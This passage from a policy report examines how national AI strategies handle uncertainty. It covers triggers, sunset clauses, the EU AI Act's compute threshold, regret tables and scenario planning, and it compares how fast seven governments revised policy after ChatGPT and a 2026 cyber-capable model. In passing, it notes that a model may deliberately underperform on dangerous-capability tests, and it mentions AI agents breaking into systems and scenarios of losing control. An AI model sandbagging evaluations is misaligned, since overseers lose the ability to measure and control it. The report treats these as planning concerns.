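Doubt can also help officials, even if they seem to prefer to avoid it. Tobacco companies encouraged doubt about the dangers of smoking to delay regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that technology leaders and investors benefit similarly from doubt about AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term *deep hype* for the promise of a transformed civilisation at some unspecified time. Almost nobody can show that such a promise has failed, whereas ordinary hype promises a product soon and collapses if the product disappoints. Unclear timelines let developers say that AGI may be close, which gives investors a reason to hurry and governments a reason not to hold developers back with rules. Because AGI may also be decades away, developers don't have to answer for a missed date. A vague definition of AGI also lets a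 company change what it is promising.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper is theoretical, relies on selected statements by company leaders, investors and writers, and does not trace how those statements affected any law. It gives several conflicting forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but most of them come from different people, who may just disagree. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 forecast, which gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, is also easy to check.

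The people discussed in the paper also want different policies. The investor Marc Andreessen opposes any slowdown, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for shutting down AI development, so his warnings can hardly be an argument for light regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves replies that talk of extinction still helps AI companies because it makes their leaders look like the natural guardians of a dangerous technology. That may be true of some executives, but it would be equally true if the danger were real. The paper also describes AGI as almost entirely speculative, but AI has advanced a long way since it was written, as the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show.

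Governments can use doubt selectively. In its plan of April 2025, the European Commission was certain enough about AI progress to seek billions for gigafactories, but it wanted more experience with the AI Act before considering new AI laws. The Commission can fairly reply that it already had a far-reaching law and wanted to see how it worked, but it did not apply the same caution to new investment.

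### How to tell whether a doubt is sincere

Readers can't observe ministers' motives, but they can check whether ministers apply a doubt even when it is inconvenient. If a government thinks it is too early to regulate AI because nobody knows what AI will do, it should have the same worry about spending billions on it. It may have a good reason to treat the two differently. In Britain's Action Plan, for example, Matt Clifford argued that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. Readers can dispute that reason because he stated it. Singapore's latest strategy is better still, because officials are tentative about both regulation and investment in computing.

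Another useful test is whether a government pays to reduce its ignorance. A government that benefits from doubt has little reason to fund a study that could settle the question against it. By this standard, the American plan to collect better statistics on AI and jobs is a good sign, because the results could show that the president's advisers were wrong to promise that AI would not replace workers.

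The hardest test of an official's sincerity about uncertainty is naming in advance a finding that would count against their own policy. An official who opposes new rules because the dangers of AI are unproven could say which result would prove those dangers. If the official then treats every result as a reason to wait, they were probably using uncertainty as an excuse.

A small ministry might fail all three tests because it lacks money or staff, and a clever one could pass them with a study it intends to ignore. The tests are also easier to apply over several years than to a single document. But they matter more than the motive, because a company or a voter mainly needs to know whether the government will act on the doubt it has expressed.

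### The case for confident documents

A government may have good reason to sound confident, because some projects succeed only if enough people expect them to. Suppose a company will build a data centre only if it sees at least a 60% chance that a power company, a chip supplier and a university will all do their part. If it thinks each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three will is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the company doesn't build. If a firm government target raises each chance to 90%, the result is about 73%, and the company builds. The other three may be making the same calculation, so the target can make its own success more likely. A minister who adds that AI might disappoint could lower those estimates again and lose a project that would have benefited everyone involved.

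Manski, who usually criticises certainty, accepts that people sometimes need to act on a shared number. For example, the United States divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states using census figures that contain errors. If each state used its own estimate, the states might never agree on how to divide the seats.

Planning for a single future also saves effort, and Manski shows when it is safe. Score every outcome from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let *p* be the probability of the future that planners assume, and let *g* be the margin by which their plan beats the next best plan in that future. Considering all the other futures can then improve the expected score by at most

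(1 − *p*) − *p* × *g*,

or by nothing if this is negative. With *p* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.1, the most they can gain is 0.01, which is hardly worth a scenario exercise. With *p* at 0.3, it is 0.67, or two-thirds of the whole scale. Experts do not agree on a probability anywhere near 90% for any one path of AI progress, so this defence of confidence is much weaker for AI than for a well-understood technology.

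The best reply to the case for confident documents is that people can coordinate around a commitment without believing a forecast. A government can promise to pay for a power line, train 10,000 engineers or keep a tax rule for ten years, and say in the same document that nobody knows how capable AI will be by then. The power company only needs to believe that the government will pay for the line, whatever it thinks about AGI. A commitment that depends on a forecast may even be less credible, because an investor who doubts the forecast will expect the government to change its mind.

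Manski explains that American accounting standards let a company report a single estimate if it describes the figure as an estimate and explains its limits. He suggests that the Congressional Budget Office keep its official number and print a range beside it. An AI strategy could likewise set one target for adoption and give a range of forecasts for what adoption will do to jobs.

Investors might still take any admission of doubt as a sign that the government is not committed. The trust experiments give some reason to think otherwise, since even vague warnings lowered trust in a number more than trust in its source. But the participants were members of the public reading about statistics, and investors with money at stake may react differently.

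The reply is also weaker when an aim makes sense only if a forecast is right. More engineers would be useful in almost any future, but Europe's gigafactories are worth their full cost only if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of computing power. An honest official can't be sure of that project while doubting the forecast behind it. Confidence can also do the most damage in such cases, because if everyone builds towards the same target and the forecast is wrong, they will all suffer the same loss.

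## How can a strategy be written so that it changes when AI surprises?

A government that admits it cannot foresee the course of AI must also decide how its policies will change when events depart from its plan. Five devices help: review dates, sunset clauses, signposts with triggers, powers to amend a law by secondary rule, and capabilities that are useful in any future.

### Five devices

The simplest way to build change into a strategy is to set a review date, such as the yearly one for Japan's AI plan. Ministers can meet that date with a short report that changes nothing. This is harder if the strategy lists the assumptions that the review must test, such as growing demand for computing, and requires a published answer on each.

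A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas a rule with only a review date stays in force if nobody acts. Congress put such a clause on the Pentagon's committee on future AI, whose mandate runs out at the end of 2027. Renewal can become a habit, though. In 2001 Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Sunset clauses also fit safety rules badly, because a deadlocked parliament could let the rules lapse by accident, so they are better suited to subsidies and emergency powers.

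A trigger ties a change to events instead of the calendar. It needs an indicator, somebody trusted to measure it, a value, and an action that a named official must take at that value. The value also has to leave enough time to act. If the action takes *L* months to prepare and the indicator doubles every *D* months, officials who want to be ready when it reaches a level *X* must set the trigger no higher than

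*X* / 2^(*L*/*D*).

Suppose a government wants new rules in force before AI can finish software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Writing the rules and hiring inspectors will take 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every seven months, that work should start when AI can finish tasks of about 27 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be 5 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, is already past both triggers. Preparation matters as much as monitoring, because drafting the rules and hiring the inspectors in advance would allow a later trigger. If only six months of work remained, the trigger at the faster pace would be about 50 hours, which AI had not quite reached in November.

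Legislators can also let a ministry or regulator change parts of a law through secondary legislation. Legislators set the aim, and officials adjust a number or a list as the technology changes. This saves time but moves decisions to people voters cannot remove, so legislators usually limit the power and keep a veto.

Finally, a government can build capabilities that it would want in almost any future, such as a staff of experts who can test AI models. It then depends less on forecasts and on the timing of a trigger. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes this case for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage. Jackson, an analyst at RAND, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson argues that if AI accidents become normal, countries should compete for the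 *net* benefits of AI, what remains after subtracting the harms from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that lost the race to advanced AI could then still overtake the winner by managing these harms better. All of Jackson's hypothetical futures assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, so they don't show how much resilience is worth building if progress stalls.

### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

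The EU's AI Act combines several of these devices in its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the law presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

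This number works as a trigger because the duties apply once a model crosses it, without anyone having to forecast what AI will do. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that recent gains have also come from techniques applied after the main training run and from giving models more computing time to answer. A rule tied only to the scale of training is therefore likely to miss some of these gains. Legislators allowed for this by letting the European Commission add individual models to the group, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

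They also expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might require a change. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, a secondary rule, under the procedure in Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

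The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

A delegated act saves less time than one might expect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a full law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. But that was unusually fast, and a delegated act can also change one number without reopening negotiations on the rest of the law.

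But the Commission has no deadline for deciding. As adopted in 2024, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 112* requires yearly checks of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and wider reports from 2028 and 2029. None of these reviews specifically covers the compute threshold. The act would earn full marks for adaptive language on the uncertainty score because it has a named indicator and fixed review dates, even though the dates do not apply to the indicator. A coder should note this gap beside the score.

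The gap has mattered in practice. In July 2024, developers had officially reported one model available in the EU as above the threshold, and outside estimates added a few more, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). That October it received Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which proposed regular reviews of the threshold. By April 2026 it still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The original threshold was still in force in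 late July.

A growing list of models also strains the people who have to check them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit stayed that size, each employee would have roughly three to eight models to check by the end of 2028 under the forecast.

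Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. France and Germany want it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. A rough calculation supports them if the purpose is to regulate only the leading models: if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow 64-fold in three years. But the threshold should fall if the purpose is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, because training also becomes more efficient, by a factor of two to six each year according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, developers could match an older model after three years with between an eighth and a 216th of the computing.

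The act leans towards the first purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This keeps the list manageable, but a model that could help somebody make a weapon is no safer once a better model appears. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues more generally that the act makes uncertainty permanent. In Carey's view, "systemic risk" is a flexible but uncertain category, and the act leaves key decisions about what it covers to private companies.

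### A regret table

Staying flexible means giving something up, which is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss. Planners can compare the two losses with a table of *regret*, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best plan for that future. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

Plan A assumes that AI will keep improving at its current pace. Plan B assumes runaway progress, in which AI quickly improves itself. Plan C proceeds in stages, with modest investment at first and stricter controls once a trigger is reached.

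| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Runaway progress | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume continuity | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0, 0, 7 | 7 |
| B: assume runaway | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5, 4, 0 | 5 |
| C: staged, with a trigger | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 |

Plan C is the most robust because its largest regret is only 2, even though it is not the best plan in any of the three futures.

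A planner who trusts probabilities might still choose A. Let *p* be the chance of runaway progress, and let the other two futures be equally likely. The expected payoffs are

A: 8.5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 8.5 − 7.5*p*

C: 7 × (1 − *p*) + 6 × *p* = 7 − *p*.

A comes out ahead only if 1.5 is greater than 6.5*p*, or when *p* is below about 23%. By the same method, B beats C only if *p* is above 60%. Between those figures, C is best on both tests.

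The AI forecasting specialists in the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 20%, which is close to the lower figure. If runaway progress were that likely, A would have a slightly higher expected value (7.0 against 6.8). But the forecasters were answering a somewhat different question, and nobody knows how far to trust their answers. A minister who doubts all such figures has good reason to look at the regrets instead.

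The result also depends on the payoffs and on how reliable the trigger is. Suppose the trigger works only half the time, and C does as badly as A in a runaway future when the trigger fails. A then has the highest expected payoff whenever *p* is below 37.5%, and C's largest regret rises to 7, the same as A's. If the trigger were reliable but runaway progress under plan A ended in a catastrophe with a payoff of −100, A would have the highest expected payoff only if *p* were below about 1.4%.

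### What analysts have proposed for AI

RAND has published several proposals for plans of this kind. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that the American Action Plan has useful short- and medium-term steps but that the country lacks a comprehensive strategy for the changes AI will bring. They reviewed existing AI strategies, developed six archetypal strategies for policymakers to draw on, and recommended several "no-regret" steps as a foundation. The regret table doesn't quite support that term, since every step uses money and staff that could have gone elsewhere.

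A later RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), explains why a plan should not rest on a date for AGI. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The estimate for the automation of all labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to write most of the first draft, recommend that governments prepare for a range of futures and match each policy to a different kind of evidence:

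- **Security rules** should respond to what models can do in tests, before companies release them.
- **Help for workers** can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity.
- **Support for research** should continue whatever the forecasts.

The advice on workers depends on legislators building retraining and unemployment insurance systems before job losses appear, even if they expand them only afterwards. Funding retraining and improving unemployment insurance may take years.

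Sarma and colleagues also give examples of triggers. They say planners should revise their longer timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. AI could reach the first trigger soon. At METR's latest pace, one more doubling would take task length from one working week to two by about March 2027. But this trigger does not specify how often AI must succeed, on which projects, or who would test it. The second trigger depends on information that AI companies hold and may not want to share.

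The same report later warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Xavier recommends nearly the opposite for public bodies. Certain abilities or patterns of misuse should automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or even suspension. Xavier also recommends reviews every three or six months. The framework synthesizes other work and includes no empirical test.

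Both positions have some merit, depending on what the trigger sets off. It makes sense to automate a response that takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as an extra round of tests. A more disruptive response, such as halting a national programme, needs judgement about circumstances that nobody could describe in advance. In that case, the trigger should require officials to make and explain a decision by a deadline, but leave the choice to them.

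A different approach is to prepare a whole plan for each possible future. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) propose this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight futures.

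The case for export controls on chips varies between these worlds. If superintelligence is achievable, hard to copy, and China is racing towards it, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them. If AI levels off and copying is easy, the controls help less, and in extreme cases they could hurt efforts to spread American systems abroad. The essay recommends preparing a plan for each world. Intelligence agencies would watch for signals such as the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment, then update the odds of each world.

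Unlike GO-Science, Sullivan and Feldman want planners to choose the world they think most likely and hedge against the worst ones. This makes it easier to set priorities, but they don't specify what level any signal must reach before officials should switch plans. Their three questions also leave out whether people can keep advanced AI under control. They discuss the danger of losing control within several worlds, but suggest a separate question about whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous only once it looks within reach. By then, officials might have little time to write new plans.

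*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* sets out what a government must be able to do in a crisis, without relying on odds. Its small team collected scenarios in four groups: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For variety, they described each group by three either-or questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that fit different combinations of answers. They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

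For each scenario, raters first decide whether a capability is relevant, whether a government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings, such as favouring capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or counting only those that could stop a crisis outright.

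In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. But under the rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use qualified in 32%. The raters thought governments would need to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. Some scenarios involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of those 12 might fail even if it had the other 11.

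These results illustrate the method more than they establish findings. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Rating every capability once for each of the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 ratings. The method also assumes a generally competent government and does not specify triggers for investing in a capability. Still, the advice to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis costs little to follow and would be sensible even if the detailed ratings were wrong.

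### Have adaptive plans worked elsewhere?

The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, is one of the most complete adaptive plans in operation. A law that took effect in 2012 created a dedicated fund and a delta commissioner, who proposes an updated programme every year. Planners test measures against several scenarios for the climate and the economy, and they reconsider the main decisions every six years. They favour measures they can adjust, such as adding more sand to the coast as the sea rises.

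Since 2017, Dutch law has also set two safety levels for each stretch of the main flood defences. On some stretches, the warning level is a yearly flood risk of one in 3,000 and the legal limit is one in 1,000. When the risk passes the warning level, the local water authority must report it. This early trigger gives the authority time to start planning repairs while the dike still meets the legal limit.

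The programme has faced at least one unwelcome surprise. After research suggested that Antarctic ice could melt faster than planners had assumed, the government began a study in 2019 of how long its strategy would work if the sea rose more quickly. The first six-yearly review kept the main course with some adjustments. This is good evidence that Dutch planners notice and investigate warnings, but weaker evidence that they would make a costly change of direction, since they have not yet needed to. They also have advantages that AI officials lack, including decades of warning and broad agreement that floods are bad.

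In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American programmes in environmental, health and safety policy that both took steps to produce new knowledge and revised their rules in response to it. They found few. Many agencies change a rule after a disaster or a lawsuit, but they can do so without any plan for gathering new knowledge.

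The US limit on fine particles in the air is one of the better examples of a rule that changed as evidence came in. The Environmental Protection Agency first set a limit in 1997, while industry disputed the evidence of harm. Congress then paid for a large research programme, with independent scientists advising on its priorities, and other researchers reanalysed the most disputed studies and confirmed their main results. The agency tightened the daily limit in 2006 and the yearly one in 2012. Air safety is another example. One federal body investigates crashes and recommends changes, while another writes the rules and must reply to the recommendations, so the investigators don't have to defend rules they wrote themselves.

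Britain's 2011 influenza strategy shows that officials can promise flexibility without preparing for it. They wrote that they could adapt their plans to other diseases, such as SARS. But they did not build the capacity to test people and trace their contacts on a large scale, because they did not expect to be able to stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Britain had to create that capacity during the COVID-19 emergency. A large exercise in 2016 had exposed weaknesses, but by June 2020 the government had addressed only 8 of its 22 lessons. In 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the strategy was outdated and lacked adaptability.

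Lists of capabilities can become outdated too. In the mid-2000s, American officials used 15 national planning scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed for emergencies. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, and the scenarios continued to shape the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

These examples are too few, and too different from AI, to show how often adaptive plans succeed. But they suggest that a promise to adapt achieves little without money for monitoring and people whose job is to act on the results. The Dutch programme and the American air rules came with both, while Britain's pandemic planners recorded lessons that the government was slow to apply.

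### Disputed triggers, skipped reviews and wary investors

A trigger can fail because people disagree about whether AI has reached it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points to climate negotiations, where disagreement about dangerous thresholds can block joint action. AI companies have published their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these differ widely, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The problem is hard to avoid because the easiest indicators to verify, such as training compute, are poor measures of danger. Tests of dangerous abilities are better measures, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

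Governments can reduce disputes by agreeing in advance who will measure and what will count as a result. The measuring body should not stand to lose from a positive result or gain from a negative one. It also helps to use several indicators and attach modest consequences to the first. A company has less reason to dispute a test that leads only to more testing than one that leads to a ban. Some disputes would remain, but without a trigger officials would have the same disputes later, with less time to resolve them.

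Officials also skip reviews, even when the law requires them. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its air quality standards every five years. It set new particle standards in 1987 but did not complete the next review until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court imposed a deadline. The case suggests that a review date works best when someone outside government can enforce it. A court can easily see that five years have passed, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a new compute threshold had become "necessary" under the AI Act.

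Legislators could instead write a rule that changes automatically if officials do nothing. For example, the EU's threshold might double every year unless the Commission published reasons for keeping it the same. But an automatic change relies on a forecast. If training suddenly became much more efficient, the threshold would keep rising when it ought to fall, so the Commission would still need the power to intervene.

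The objection about investment is the most serious for ministers who want data centres and AI companies in their country. A firm may hesitate to build if it cannot tell which rules will apply when the building opens. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as an early test of how adaptable regulation fits with legal predictability, and Carey's criticism of "systemic risk" raises the same difficulty. In the regret table, plan C does a little worse than plan A when progress is slow or continues, and lost investment could be one reason.

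But a rule that never changes can also deter investment. France and Germany asked for a new threshold because they thought the old one burdened their companies. Firms most need to know how and when a rule can change. Legislators can require notice, limit the size of each change, and exempt models that are already in use unless they prove dangerous. A developer can plan around a threshold that moves once a year, by no more than a factor of ten, with six months' warning. Planning is harder when experts and governments already call a threshold outdated and the Commission has not said whether the threshold will change.

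## Did governments with more hedged or adaptive language revise policy faster?

If the wording of a strategy matters, governments that express doubt or provide for change should act sooner when AI surprises them. No published study seems to have tested this. *The Politics of Policy Robustness* (El-Taliawi and Goyal, 2026) is the closest work. It reviews 312 publications on adaptive policy in general and finds that only two analysed how adaptive policymaking unfolds over time. Most of the others develop methods or apply them to a field such as water management.

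El-Taliawi and Goyal also give reasons to doubt the link. Groups that benefit from an adaptive plan may defend it at every review, and officials may ignore a trigger because they prefer stability. Agencies may also fail to carry out the reviews they promise. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

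*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI-controlled robots and machines, proposes measuring how long institutions take to respond, but leaves this to later studies. The uncertainty scores allow a small test, but it covers only seven governments and two surprises, so it can only illustrate how a proper test would work.

### Two surprises and a rule for counting

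The first capability surprise is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The technology was older, since OpenAI had released its GPT-3 model in 2020, but few ministers had noticed it before ChatGPT made it hard to miss.

The second surprise is harder to date because it came in stages. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement had leaked in March. That summer, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. 7 April is the best starting point because governments then had official evidence of what the model could do. The break-ins belong to the same surprise because they, like the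 model's findings, showed that AI could attack computer systems largely by itself.

The revision lag is the time from the surprise to the first binding or funded policy change made in response. Funding counts because many governments responded to ChatGPT by investing in hardware and software, as CNAS's *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024) notes, while others wrote rules. Voluntary agreements do not count. The policy text, or the officials who presented it, must also give the new capability as a reason, which excludes money planned earlier. For example, the $140 million for AI research institutes that the White House announced in May 2023 does not count, because the competition for that money had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

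### The first responses to ChatGPT

| Government | First binding or funded response | Date | Lag in days | Uncertainty score | Adaptive points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million for a taskforce | 24 April 2023 | 145 | 6 | 2 |
| China | Measures on generative AI | 13 July 2023 | 225 | 4 | 3 |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | S$70 million for language models | 4 December 2023 | 369 | 0 | 0 |
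| Canada | C$2.4 billion AI package | 7 April 2024 | 494 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models | 1 August 2024 | 610 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | AI promotion law | 28 May 2025 | 910 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are for the first strategies, from 2017 to 2021. The EU, Canada and Japan had updated theirs by November 2022, but the updates have no scores. The American score is for Trump's 2019 order, which was still in force.

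Some of these responses are much more clearly about ChatGPT than others. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* names ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology the taskforce would work on. Chinese regulators wrote their measures specifically for generative AI. They had issued rules on AI-made media in the month ChatGPT appeared, and Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* cites those rules as a striking example of regulation that quickly became outdated. President Biden's order gave the speed of AI progress as a reason to act but did not name ChatGPT. Singapore's funding was for building language models, and a larger commitment of S$1 billion over five years followed, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

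The European case is mixed. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so only the rules that legislators later added for general-purpose models count as a response. According to MLex's *Global AI regulation taking diverse approaches, from rules-based to principles-based*, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for these models. Negotiators settled the matter only after three days of talks in December 2023. The rules became law in August 2024 but did not apply to companies for another year.

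Canada's package covered AI in general, so it has the weakest link to ChatGPT. Japan's date is also debatable. Its 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for companies, so calling it binding is generous. Japan's government had also funded computing for generative AI in November 2023, as part of a general economic stimulus. Counting that funding would cut Japan's lag from 910 days to 364.

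### Working out the rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. Here one ordering runs from the highest uncertainty score to the lowest, and the other from the shortest lag to the longest. If *d* is the difference between a government's two ranks and *n* is the number of governments, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A value of 1 means that the higher a government scored, the faster it responded, without exception. A value of −1 means the exact reverse, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. The United States, Singapore and Canada all scored 0, so each gets rank 6, the average of ranks 5, 6 and 7.

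| Government | Rank by score | Rank by lag | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Japan | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| United States | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Singapore | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 32, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 32) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.43.

The short formula is slightly off when ranks tie. The exact method, an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, gives 0.41.

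With seven cases, a coefficient has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% test, which means the squared differences must add up to 12 or less. Chance alone would produce a coefficient that far from zero less than one time in twenty. Randomly shuffling the seven lags would give 0.41 or more nearly a fifth of the time.

The result also depends heavily on Britain and China, which rank first and second in both orderings. Among the other five governments, the correlation is reversed (−0.78) because the EU and Japan scored higher than the other three but responded last.

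Other reasonable choices change the figure, but none makes it convincing. Counting Japan's 2023 funding gives 0.52. Dating the European response from August 2025, when the rules began to apply, gives 0.37. Scoring the United States on its candid 2016 report instead of the 2019 order gives 0.59.

With the adaptive markers alone, the coefficient is only 0.11. This weakens the case that language speeds up revision, because a promise to monitor AI and revise the plan should affect speed more than an admission of doubt. The EU had promised yearly reviews and was still the second slowest to revise.

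### The first responses in 2026

Only two governments seem to have made a binding or funded response to the second surprise by 5 December 2026, 242 days after it.

| Government | First binding or funded response | Lag in days | Uncertainty score | Adaptive points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £90 million for cyber security, 22 April | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| United States | Executive order, 2 June | 56 | 6 | 3 |
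| China | None yet | 242 so far | 3 | 2 |
| European Union | None yet | 242 so far | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | None yet | 242 so far | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | None yet | 242 so far | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | None yet | 242 so far | 0 | 0 |

The 15-day figure probably overstates how quickly Britain responded. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) named Mythos and said that it had found flaws that people had missed for more than two decades. But he introduced the funding earlier in the speech, after describing a rise in serious cyber incidents that began before Mythos. According to the UK Government press release, the money will go through existing schemes over three years. Officials can hardly design a spending programme in two weeks, so they had probably planned much of it already. The funding still counts here because the press release presents the speech as a response to advances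 in frontier AI.

A stricter reading would date the UK's response to Mythos to September, 153 days after the announcement. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament that month, AI minister Narayan (2026) reported that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan described the summer's break-ins and tests by the AI Security Institute, in which the length of cyber tasks that AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months. Narayan also listed £210 million for the Government Cyber Action Plan, but UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) dates that plan to 6 January, so it cannot be a response to Mythos.

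The American order is a clearer case. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) says that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". It does not name Mythos, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) calls the model a major driver of the government's discussions. The order required federal agencies to strengthen their network defences within 30 days. It is voluntary for AI companies, which may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

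The White House had taken a smaller step in May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). On 29 September, six AI companies and Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

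None of the other five governments has done anything since April that counts as a policy revision. In November, China's planning agency only promised that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The EU amended its AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission had proposed the amendment in 2025. Singapore issued its framework for AI agents in January, before the surprise. Japan's first yearly revision is due by the end of December.

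Singapore's strategy update in May and Canada's new strategy in June are the hardest to classify. Both governments wrote that AI was moving fast, but neither presented its document as a response to Mythos, and both had other reasons to publish, so the table keeps them as open cases.

### What to do with governments that have not acted

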